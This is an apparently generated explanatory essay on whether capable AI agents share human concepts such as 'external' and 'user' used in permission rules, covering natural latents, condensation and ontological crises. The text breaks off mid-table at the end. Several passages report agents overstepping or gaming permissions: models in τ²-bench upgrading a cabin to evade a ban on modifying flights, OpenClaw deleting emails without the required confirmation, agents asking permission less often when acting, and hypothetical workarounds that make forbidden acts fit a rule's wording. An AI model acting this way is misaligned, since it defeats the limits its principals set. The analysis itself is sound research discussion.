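# Whether human permission concepts such as "account", "network", "user" and "external" would be shared by a capable AI agent

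## What a written permission asks an AI agent to understand

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more, carries out tasks by operating other software. It can read files, send messages, run commands and spend money with little supervision. People limit what an agent may do by writing permissions, many of them in ordinary language, whose effect depends on a few common words such as "account", "network", "user" and "external". These permissions work as intended only if the agent applies those words to the same things their author would. This is largely a drafting problem with present agents, but it also becomes a philosophical problem with agents far more capable than people, because they might not sort things into the categories people use.

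*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine language models with ordinary software components to call and run external tools. A tool can be almost anything a program can operate, such as a database, a browser or a payment service. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that older software also acted on people's behalf, but it chose from a predefined set of actions in an environment its programmers had modelled explicitly. A present-day agent receives a goal in natural language, makes its own plan, picks tools by reading their descriptions, and revises the plan as results come back. The person who sets the task therefore cannot list beforehand everything the agent will do.

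### Why people write rules in advance

One way to cope with this is to have the agent stop before each action and wait for approval, but people do not stay attentive for long, an effect that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They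 were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, but that would not explain why their refusal rate fell during the session.

A person who writes a standing rule has to concentrate only once, but how much this helps depends on how much the rule settles. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action separately. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who set them blocked fewer of the unrequested actions, by about 20 percentage points. They had chosen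 "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions case by case. A rule saves attention only where it commits the person to a decision in advance, and its wording then has to sort cases that person has not seen.

### Exact lists and plain words

The older way to commit in advance is an access-control list. The glossary entry *access control list*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a mechanism that lists the entities permitted to use a resource and the kind of access each one has. The entries are exact identifiers, such as login names or the numerical addresses of machines. When a request arrives, software checks whether its identifier matches one on the list. This check doesn't require anyone to know what the resource is for or why an entry is there.

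This exactness can let commands through unchecked, as Anthropic's configuration guide for Claude Code shows. A user can require a prompt before any command that begins with `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository. But if the agent writes the command as `git -C <dir> push`, with a folder named in the middle, the pattern does not match and no prompt appears. The guide's remedy is a further check that inspects the full text of the command. Claude Code also accepts rules in plain language, which a model reads when it reviews the agent's actions. Many of these rules list the code repositories, storage locations and web domains the organization trusts, so that the model stops blocking routine internal work. Anthropic describes these entries as "prose, not regex" (a regex is a text-matching pattern) and advises people to write them as they would describe their systems to a new engineer.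 A request to "clean up the repo" does not count as permission to force-push, which means overwriting the shared copy, whereas a request to "force-push this branch" does. The outcome of such rules depends on how the model interprets the words, not on the exact form of a command.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, draw the same contrast between the binary boundaries of traditional access control and natural-language instructions, which are ambiguous and depend on context. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the everyday example of telling an agent "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify a spending limit, the acceptable airports, whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket, or who may see the traveller's identity documents.

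Readers who know all the words in a rule can still disagree about what it covers. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gave five language models 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic uses to train its models, and had them judge whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. Many of these rules are far vaguer than anything in a typical access policy (one requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit"), so the rate of disagreement does not carry over to a word like "account".

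A system could translate the plain sentence into an exact list to try to get the benefits of both, but some person or program would still have to interpret the sentence before the agent acts. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that combined a low burden on the user, a formal specification and enforcement without AI judgment. Yan built one part of such a translation, a language model that sorts tools into plain categories by consequence. On 100 tools new to it, many chosen because they were hard to classify, the model agreed with human labellers on a tool's main action 90% of the time and on the full set of actions 69% of the time.

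### An example rule and its boundary terms

Consider a company that gives an agent the following permission:

> The agent may act through the team's **accounts**. It may not connect outside the company **network**. It may not send customer records to **external** parties unless a **user** **approves**.

The words in bold are boundary terms, meaning words that determine which actions a permission rule covers. "Approves" is grouped with another boundary term, "authorized", because the whole passage is meant to separate what the company has authorized from what it has not. Zhang and colleagues note that being able to delete files does not give an agent permission to delete them. Other expressions in the rule, such as "customer records", also need interpreting, but "account", "network", "external", "user" and "authorized" recur in almost every permission of this sort.

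An administrator could write a rough equivalent of the permission as a list of three login names, a range of machine addresses and every email address that ends in the company's domain. Software would apply the list without error. But the list would let the agent send customer records to a contractor who has a company email address and also works for a competitor, and it would stop the agent from writing to the company's outside lawyers. The administrator may want either result or neither, and the list does not show which.

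Philosophers call the set of things a term applies to its extension. The extension of "external party" in this rule is a set of people and organizations that either includes the contractor or does not. The intended meaning of the term is the extension that the rule's author would endorse, including in cases the author never considered. This standard is demanding because the author may have no ready answer, and two authors may use the same words but want different things. People often disagree even about the same short scenario. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer science students whether an agent should act, seek permission, request a missing fact or refuse in each of 156 situations, and they were unanimous in only 79. Intended meaning is therefore sometimes indeterminate, and in those cases an agent that departs from one person's reading has not clearly misunderstood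 anything.

The agent interprets the rule using its own categories. Its world model is its internal picture of what exists and how those things behave, which it uses to predict and plan. Zhu (2026) warns in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use the term loosely, and such a model need not capture every aspect of the world. There is a mathematical reason to think that capable agents have one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to the optimum on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

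These results are about predicting what the environment will do next, given what the agent does now. Two agents could predict equally well where a message will arrive and who will read it, and still group the readers differently. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the further claim that a wide variety of capable learners in the same world come to use many of the same concepts.

### Three questions about each term

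Three questions help to locate where a boundary term might fail:

1. Would a capable agent have the concept at all?
2. What fixes the term's extension?
3. Does the term still pick out what the author meant in cases the author did not foresee, including cases in which the agent itself can change the facts?

To have a concept in the sense that matters here, an agent needs some part of its world model to track the things the concept covers well enough to make predictions about them. The agent need not care about those things, just as an anthropologist can have the concept of a taboo without obeying it. Present systems usually have the concepts behind the boundary terms in the example, since a language model that has read a lot of human writing can define all of them. It is less obvious that a much more capable agent would have them, because it would also have learned from other sources and may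 plan in finer categories than people use.

Words differ in what determines their extension. "Tree" is a physically grounded term, so its extension rests on facts that hold whatever people believe or agree. An oak would keep its trunk and roots if everyone forgot about it. "Christmas" is an institutional term, whose extension depends on people collectively recognizing or recording something. No measurement of 25 December would reveal a holiday to someone who knew nothing of what people do on it, and some Orthodox churches celebrate on 7 January. "Left" is a relational term, which applies only relative to a chosen point of reference. When two people face each other across a table, a cup to the left of one is to the right of the other.

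A term can be of more than one kind. "Abroad" is relational, because it depends on which country one starts from, and institutional, because borders exist through the recognition of states. An agent needs different information to apply each kind of term. With good enough instruments, it could find the trees in an unfamiliar country without consulting anybody. It would need the local calendar or local people to identify the public holidays, and it could not tell what is on the left without knowing whose left the speaker meant. Greater intelligence would help it guess what is in a record, but it would still need to check the record.

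A term can meet both conditions and still later fail to restrict the agent as the permission's author intended. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found a clear case in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents. Under the airline's policy, an agent may not modify a basic economy flight, but it may change the cabin class of any reservation. If a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a different flight, the agent can upgrade the cabin, so that the ticket is no longer basic economy, and then modify the flight. Some models attempted this and others refused. Two of the benchmark's tasks depend on whether this is allowed, and in a later version the maintainers made it correct in one and incorrect in the other.

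Under that policy, the agent can change a ticket so that it no longer counts as "basic economy", though whoever wrote the policy presumably thought of the fare class as something the customer arrived with. The term itself is clear, and at each moment it applies to exactly the tickets it should. Agents working under the example rule might similarly create a new account in the team's name, attach an outside machine to the company network, or have someone issue a company address to the intended recipient of the records. Each of these steps would make the forbidden act fit the rule's wording. Good tools can prevent some of these workarounds. In the retail tasks that Cao also examined, modifying an order gave it a status that blocked further changes, and the ambiguities in the retail policy did not affect the results.

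### Having a concept and obeying a rule

An agent may understand a rule and still break it. In February 2026, a safety director at Meta told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to confirm before acting on her email inbox, but it began deleting messages in bulk. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* traced the failure to the agent's limited working memory. When the session grew too long, the system compressed its record of the conversation and lost the instruction. There is no sign that the agent lacked the concept of confirmation.

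Pochampally found a similar gap in controlled experiments. Ten models first judged proposed actions, with "ask for permission" among the options. They then received 48 of the same situations as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including that the instructions for the second never mentioned permission. Three of the models also took tests in which a written policy determined the right decision, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. So current models can follow an explicit rule closely when it is clear how the rule applies. How often agents exceed their permission in less clear-cut conditions is a separate empirical question.

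The reverse failure is harder to notice. An agent could remember the example rule, give it full weight and never knowingly break it, but still not count the contractor as an "external party" when the person who wrote the rule would. Reminding the agent of the rule or making it more obedient would not help. A second system monitoring the agent would catch the error only if its own use of "external" were closer to the writer's.

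## When two minds are guaranteed to share a concept

John Wentworth, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits it into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

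For example, someone at the bottom of a hill who wants to know when a sled will arrive needs its position and speed, but not the arrangement of molecules in its runners. "Far away" covers time as well as space. Trees of one species have nearly the same genetic sequence because they inherited it from common ancestors, so examining one tree reveals something about another on a different continent. Biologists had good reason to believe in such a sequence long before anyone could read it, so a mind can have a concept without knowing many of the facts about it.

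One of these claims can be false while another is true. The world might be easy to summarize in ways that people never put into words, or people might rely on some concepts that only creatures like them would need. In a set of slides, Wentworth claims only that "most" human concepts are summaries of this sort, so the terms in a permission rule could be exceptions.

Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a more mathematical one. A proof of convergence has to overcome a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which is that models with identical predictions can have completely different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when one agent can still be sure that its concept is recoverable from another agent's model.

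### Two models of the same observations

Suppose Alice and Bob each build a model of the same environment. Both are Bayesian agents, meaning they assign probabilities to possibilities and revise them as evidence comes in. Real minds do not literally work this way, but *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), an explainer on Wentworth and Lorell's research, defends the assumption by arguing that anything under strong pressure to predict well will behave much like a Bayesian agent.

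Each model covers at least two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each also contains a latent variable, a quantity that the agent infers to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Alice's is $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda^B$, and the two may be nothing alike. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B]$$

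where $M^A$ and $M^B$ are their models. They also assume that each agent's latent variable fully explains how the two observations are related. This is the mediation condition:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\; P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

In words, once an agent knows $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ would tell it nothing more about $X_2$.

A sealed box of gas that has settled to an even temperature is an example. Let $X_1$ be the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in a small region on the left, and $X_2$ the same for a region on the right. The two are related, since a hot left side means a hot right side. But if you already know the temperature, knowing $X_1$ barely helps you predict $X_2$, because chaotic collisions scramble all the other information. Temperature therefore mediates between the regions, at least approximately.

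Temperature also meets a second condition, redundancy, which requires that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent variable:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. An accurate measurement of either region gives the temperature of the whole box. In practice the answer will be slightly uncertain, so the approximate version requires only that $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon$ for each observation. Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty.

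Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. Small changes to the gas example show why both conditions are needed. If Alice's variable consists of the temperature plus the position of one molecule on the left, it still mediates, but nobody could work it out from the right-hand region. If her variable is only whether the gas is above 20°C, either region will usually reveal it, but it no longer mediates, because an extremely hot left side would still be evidence that the right side is extremely hot and not just warm. The temperature itself satisfies both conditions because it contains everything the two regions have in common and nothing else.

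Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the same value can be computed from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, and the two observations are independent once that value is known.

### Why a mediator determines any redundant variable

The central theorem is that if $\Lambda$ is any mediator and $\Lambda'$ is any redundant variable over the same observations, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. When the conditions hold exactly, an observer can compute one copy of $\Lambda'$ from $X_1$ and another from $X_2$, and the two copies are always equal. Given $\Lambda$, the two observations are independent, so the copies must be independent too. A quantity can be independent of its own exact copy only if it has just one possible value, so $\Lambda'$ must be fixed once $\Lambda$ is known.

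Small errors in the conditions produce only a small error in the conclusion. With two observations,

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where the terms on the right measure how far the variables fall short of perfect mediation and perfect redundancy.

If Alice's concept is a natural latent, it is redundant, and Bob's latent variable mediates by assumption, so his variable is guaranteed to determine hers. Alice doesn't need to know anything else about how Bob thinks. He might track every molecule on the left side of the box and have no word for temperature, but a translator with full access to his model could still compute the temperature from what he tracks. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each variable determines the other, so they carry the same information.

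Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice's concept is guaranteed to follow from Bob's only if hers is a natural latent. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows $X_1$ cannot learn anything further from it about $X_2$. Alice's concept would then have to follow from $X_1$ alone. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her concept would have to follow from $X_2$ alone too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

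This half of the proof relies on very strange versions of Bob, because the guarantee has to hold for every model that satisfies the assumptions, including ones that no real learner would build. Agents that resemble each other, or that learned from each other's writing, could share many concepts that are not natural latents. If "account" is not a natural latent, a capable agent might still have the concept, but we would need a different argument to show that it does.

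Bob's model can also determine a concept that Bob does not have. The molecule-tracking Bob could compute the temperature from what he knows, but he may never do so. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that real agents usually would. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so an agent with limited memory that needs to predict one observation from the other has a reason to store it and discard the rest. This is plausible for any agent with limited resources, but the theorem does not prove it.

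### Two thousand flips of a coin

A worked example in the same paper shows how large the errors are in practice. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches of flips are the observations $X_1$ and $X_2$.

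The bias mediates exactly, because each flip is independent of the others once the bias is known. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant. Carol can calculate it from the first batch and usually guess it from the second, since a coin that favours heads will almost always produce more heads both times. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Carol needs to guess across batches in only one direction, so the bound can be tightened to about 0.058 bits.

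Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. We can estimate the bias to within roughly 0.03 from a thousand flips, so the two medians are likely to disagree only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Such coins make up around 6% of the possibilities, and for them the median is almost equally likely to be heads or tails. The average error can therefore look tiny even when most of it falls on borderline cases. This should concern people who write permission rules, because they most need an agent to share their meaning in those cases.

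The example also shows that the theorem applies when one concept is finer than the other. An agent that knows a coin's precise bias can easily work out the median, but an agent that remembers only the median can't recover the bias, because a coin that lands heads 55% of the time and one that lands heads 95% of the time will both usually have a median of heads. So a capable agent that plans in finer categories than people use may still have theirs.

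### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee applies only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations in question, though they can disagree about other things. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires these predictions to match exactly. A far more capable agent would presumably predict many things better than people can, and its probabilities would then differ from theirs. This difficulty is easy to miss in the gas example because chaos keeps everyone ignorant of the same details. It is harder to ignore when the question is whether a particular contractor will leak customer records.

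Agents can also differ in what they can observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of Neptune, which was a latent variable in most scientists' model of the solar system but observable to Johann Galle through a telescope. In a company, an administrator might infer from an alarm that a server has failed, while an agent reads the server's condition directly. The theorem can still apply to such a pair if they share other observations, but someone has to identify those observations.

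The agents must also divide the observations in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate regions of space or moments in time, although the mathematics does not require this. Carol's 2,000 flips support an approximate natural latent when she treats them as two large batches. If she treated each flip as a separate observation, the bias would fail the redundancy condition badly, because a single flip reveals very little about it. For 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, the paper similarly recommends comparing the first 500 rolls with the last 500, because the error bound worsens as the number of parts grows.

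Even where the agents do share a natural latent, the theorem doesn't connect it to a word. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that to communicate, agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents over which parts of the world. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have sorted the world into a fairly small number of candidate meanings. That is good evidence that people have similar candidates in mind. But interpreting a permission rule often requires choosing between candidates that agree in nearly every familiar case. An agent might have one concept for everyone without a company email address and another for everyone who owes the company no duty of confidentiality, and a few examples of "external parties" would probably fit both.

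The theorem also does not cover what an agent wants. An agent that shared the company's concept of an external party could use it to comply with the rule or to predict when someone would notice a breach.

### Whether concepts depend on senses and goals

Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that minds converge on the same concepts mostly because the minds are alike, not because of anything in the world. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white camera, only the first will form the concept of blue. Someone on a remote island who has never encountered a laptop will have no concept of one. Memory limits matter too, since a mind that could keep track of every detail would not need summaries.

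Harwood's best example is a small game that isolates the effect of goals. An agent moves a cursor around a grid of 36 squares, each black or white, and flips their colours. One agent scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. If its program has to be short, it will probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". A second agent sees the same grid under the same limits, but scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. It will have categories for the rim and the middle rather than the halves. Harwood concludes that the hypothesis has to be restricted to minds with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, and that with so many restrictions it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

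In the comments on Harwood's essay, Wentworth accepts only the restriction about surroundings. Wentworth argues that different senses slow convergence, but capable minds overcome them. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once people had instruments to detect them. Wentworth says that constraints and goals need not be similar either, and that a failure to converge across different ones would be among the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. However, the goals and constraints must reward fairly general abilities, and the agent must actually acquire those abilities. Wentworth claims that efficient, correct reasoning uses natural abstractions. A mind can always avoid them by simulating everything in detail, but this might take exponentially more computation. It can also use a bad summary and make mistakes.

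Neither agent in Harwood's game needs general abilities, so the game is not a counterexample to that version of the hypothesis. But it does show that some categories come from an agent's goal. Each round begins with a random arrangement of colours, and if the squares are independent, there is no pattern for a latent variable to summarize. Only the scoring makes "top half" worth representing. Some of the distinctions in a permission rule may also come from a goal. For example, a company may treat its outside lawyers as internal and its former staff as external for reasons that make sense only given what it is trying to protect.

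Another reader of Harwood's essay replied that if both agents play on the same board, the one that scores for halves has to learn about the rim and the middle to predict its opponent's moves. Other minds are part of an agent's environment, so it is useful for the agent to know the categories that guide their behaviour. Harwood had already discussed a similar case with honeybees, whose dances tell other bees where to find nectar. People can learn what the dances mean, but it took years of study, and most people never bother. An agent that works inside a company has a much stronger incentive to understand what its colleagues mean by "external" than most people have to understand bees. How strong that incentive remains will depend on how much the agent needs to cooperate with people or predict what they will do.

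An agent that cared about the position of one particular gas molecule, and not about temperature at all, still wouldn't need a rival concept. Ordinary measurements of the gas now add almost nothing to what you can predict from its temperature, pressure and volume about where that molecule will be much later. But an observer that could record every molecule with extreme accuracy would have more information and might summarize the gas differently. So whether an abstraction is natural depends on what its users can measure. Wentworth's point about infrared suggests that capable minds will extend their measurements in similar directions. That is a reasonable prediction about technology, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

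### Whether there are too many natural concepts

Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, has objected that there are too many natural abstractions. We can summarize what a large collection of dogs have in common, but we can also summarize what the grey dogs have in common, or the grey dogs with three legs. Steiner was concerned that an AI system might find many reasonable summaries of human values, only some of which people would want it to act on.

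*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if more learning methods favour it, with extra weight for efficient ones, and if efficient models of the world represent it more simply. AI systems would then tend to use the most natural candidate. The author is not confident in this position. Its main weakness is that the values people would want a powerful system to pursue are probably not the most natural candidate. The reply concedes this and proposes instead a minimal summary of what those values have in common. A commenter asked why that was not the stumbling block Steiner had described. The author answered that the minimal summary would itself be safe to pursue, but gave no argument for this.

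Wentworth and Lorell's theorem helps locate the disagreement. It shows that all exact natural latents for a given pair of observations carry the same information. There are many different latents because there are many ways to choose the observations. For example, all dogs, grey dogs and three-legged dogs are different collections with different summaries. The remaining problem is matching a speaker's word to one of these latents, and ranking them by naturalness helps only if speakers usually mean the most natural one. They probably do for "dog", but someone writing a permission rule often has a narrower category in mind, such as outside parties who have not signed a particular agreement.

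Steiner's *Take 5* raises the nearly opposite concern that learners might find too few abstractions. Once a neural network has found one way to solve a problem, training gives it little pressure to find a second. For example, an agent might learn about external parties from thousands of messages in which every outsider had an outside email address. It could score perfectly by checking the address, so it would have no reason to learn anything about employment or confidentiality until it met a contractor with a company address, and nobody might correct it then. Wentworth's requirement of general ability partly answers this, because an agent that faces varied problems will find that many of its shortcuts fail. But training pushes the agent to replace a shortcut only where the failure lowers the agent's score, and a case that the rule's author never imagined is unlikely to have come up in training.

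### Gases, dogs and conventions

The examples in Wentworth and Lorell's paper are a gas, a coin, a die and a randomly changing system in which some property stays constant. These are far from concepts like friendship, loyalty or an authorized user. The range of examples may be narrow partly because the field is small. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers.

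Even an everyday concept like "dog" can fail the redundancy condition. It is not redundant over atoms, because no single atom in a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog. One remedy is to choose larger parts, such as two random groups of a thousand dogs, since either group would give a good idea of what dogs are generally like. Another is to weaken the condition. *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes a version in which the latent variable must be recoverable from all the observations but one, rather than from each of them alone. This version covers more concepts, but it no longer supports the simple argument in which one agent computes the same value twice from separate evidence.

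*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* raises another unsolved problem, how minds keep overlapping concepts apart. An orange is a fruit and also roughly a ball, and facts about how things fly when thrown apply to balls, oranges and many other objects. It is unclear whether the world favours one way of dividing such facts among concepts or whether each mind is free to choose its own. The words in a permission rule also overlap. One person may be an employee, a user, an account holder and, in some other capacity, an outside party.

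However, the two conditions don't require the observations to be physical. Suppose an artist draws a random pattern of green lines and sends a copy to a friend, and each of them then adds purple lines. The green pattern is a natural latent over the two finished pictures because each picture shows it in full and, for someone who knows the pattern, the purple lines in one picture give no information about those in the other. Physics gives no reason to prefer this pattern to any other, but anyone who needs to predict one picture from the other will want to remember it. Conventions and institutions could also be natural latents if enough people or documents carry the same information, as copies of an account record do.

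Such a latent exists only in an environment that contains the copies. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* makes this point about natural latents in general, using the example of aliens who arrive on Earth without our concepts but acquire some of them by looking around with senses that overlap with ours. It adds that language models have mostly observed human text, not the physical world. This makes it harder for them to learn about gases but may make it easier to learn about conventions, since people write many of them down. However, a general description of how companies use "external" does not show what one particular company decided last week.

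A commenter on Harwood's essay argues that if human history ran again, people would probably not end up with the metre, but they would certainly have the concept of distance and would still find trees taller than grass. Similarly, an agent might arrive independently at the idea of a boundary between an organization and everyone else, but still have to look up where a given organization has drawn it.

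### Condensation and the choice of questions

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns one latent variable and a fixed set of observations, whereas a world model contains many concepts at different levels of generality. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with whole systems of latent variables. It starts from what Eisenstat calls the given variables. Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) suggests thinking of these as questions an agent needs to be able to answer, and uses the example of an information desk to explain the theory.

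Visitors bring a clerk one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with every question it helps answer. The clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the only goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. If two answers rely on the same material, that material should go in its own notebook with both tags. Otherwise it would have to appear in two notebooks, and the clerk would fetch it twice for a visitor with both questions. Each notebook corresponds to a latent variable, so a good filing system corresponds to a good set of concepts.

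Kirchner (2026) works through a small case in *Elementary condensation*. A fair coin selects a topic, either animals or tools. Three words follow, each chosen at random from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. Each word carries two bits of information, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. The first two words together carry three bits, because they share the topic. To answer a question about those two words, a system that stores each word in its own notebook has to fetch four bits, because the topic is in both notebooks. If the topic has a separate notebook with tags for all three words, the system fetches three bits, which is the minimum. If that notebook has tags for only the second and third words, the first word's notebook has to include the topic again, and the total goes back up to four.

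Eisenstat calls a system perfect if it achieves the minimum for every combination of questions. Gillen and Chiang explain that this requires each latent variable to be recoverable from any single given variable it helps to answer, much as one word is enough to reveal the topic. If two systems for the same given variables are both perfect, any concept in one, together with all the broader concepts above it, carries the same information as the corresponding bundle in the other. The systems may distribute that information differently among the levels. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result, in which one latent variable helps to answer every question and each of the others helps to answer only one.

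Shared concepts therefore depend heavily on which questions the agents have to answer. If the desk only had to answer questions about Kirchner's first word, there would be no reason to give the topic its own notebook. How often each question comes up doesn't matter if a perfect system exists, because that system is the most efficient for every question at once. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski compares this with natural latents and observes that both theories assume the agents already share a few variables, then derive further shared concepts from them.

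Frequency starts to matter when no perfect system exists, which Demski notes can easily happen. Suppose Anna and Ben each toss a fair coin, and the desk has to answer three questions: how Anna's coin landed, how Ben's landed, and whether the two matched. One filing system gives each answer its own notebook. Another has notebooks only for the two tosses. Both are also tagged for the matching question, and the clerk has to compare them to answer it.

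| What the visitor asks | Fewest bits possible | Three separate notebooks | Two shared notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Anna's coin landed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the coins matched | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| How both coins landed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Separate notebooks are better if most visitors want to know only whether the coins matched, and shared notebooks if most ask everything. Two agents with the same facts and the same list of questions could organize their knowledge differently because people ask them some of those questions more often than others.

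Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world, and prefers to talk about what agents have in common. Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation does not yet reflect this preference, because it also picks out a single correct set of concepts when its conditions hold. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) looks for looser conditions that more realistic systems could satisfy. In one example, the hidden facts are the biases of many dice, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two of them. If every die contributes to enough observations, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, two good models should have matching concepts for each die. If some dice do contribute to nearly the same observations, Eisenstat expects a weaker result, in which each concept in one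 model follows from a small group of concepts in the other. An agent might then lack a single concept of a user but have three or four concepts that together determine who the users are.

These results concern what good systems must have in common, and they don't show that real learners build such systems. Kirchner scored features extracted from small language models. The scores often ranked the extraction methods sensibly, but Kirchner did not test whether two high-scoring sets of concepts agree. The choice of given variables affected this experiment too. Kirchner used each word's position in a passage as the variables, and found shared concepts in the openings of children's stories, where "once upon a time" reliably comes first, but none in random stretches of web text. Kirchner suggests that dividing the text into grammatical phrases might have given a different result.

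At the company in the permission example, an agent that only has to deliver messages needs to know which addresses work and who reads them. The person who wrote the rule also needs to know who would be liable for a leak and who has promised to keep the records confidential. If the agent never has to answer those last two questions, condensation gives no reason to expect it to categorize the outside lawyers and the contractor as the rule's author would.

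## Whether more capable systems keep human concepts

An agent can share a rule's concepts when someone writes the rule and lose them later as it learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its ontology, the set of things and states in its world model. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the goal no longer refers to anything definite, and the agent cannot plan until it translates the goal into the new model's terms.

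A programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which the agent receives in the same form whatever it believes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. The same applies to permissions. The company in the example rule wants to keep customer records away from outside parties, and the records could leak another way even if the log contained no messages that broke the rule.

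### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's solution is a map, $\phi$, from each state of the new model to a state of the old one. The old goal is a utility function $U$, which gives every old state a number for how desirable it is. To evaluate a new state, the agent finds the matching old state and looks up its number. If the match is uncertain, the agent takes an average:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_{s} \phi(s \mid s')\, U(s)$$

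where $\phi(s \mid s')$ is the probability that the new state $s'$ corresponds to the old state $s$.

With good maps between the old and new models, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction the new model makes directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and matching states should produce similar sensor readings. De Blanc adds up the mismatches and has a program search for the maps with the smallest total.

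In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table below shows how the best map from ten runs of the program matches the cells. The last row shows what the same map would do if the goal were instead to stand in the second of the four old cells.

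| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
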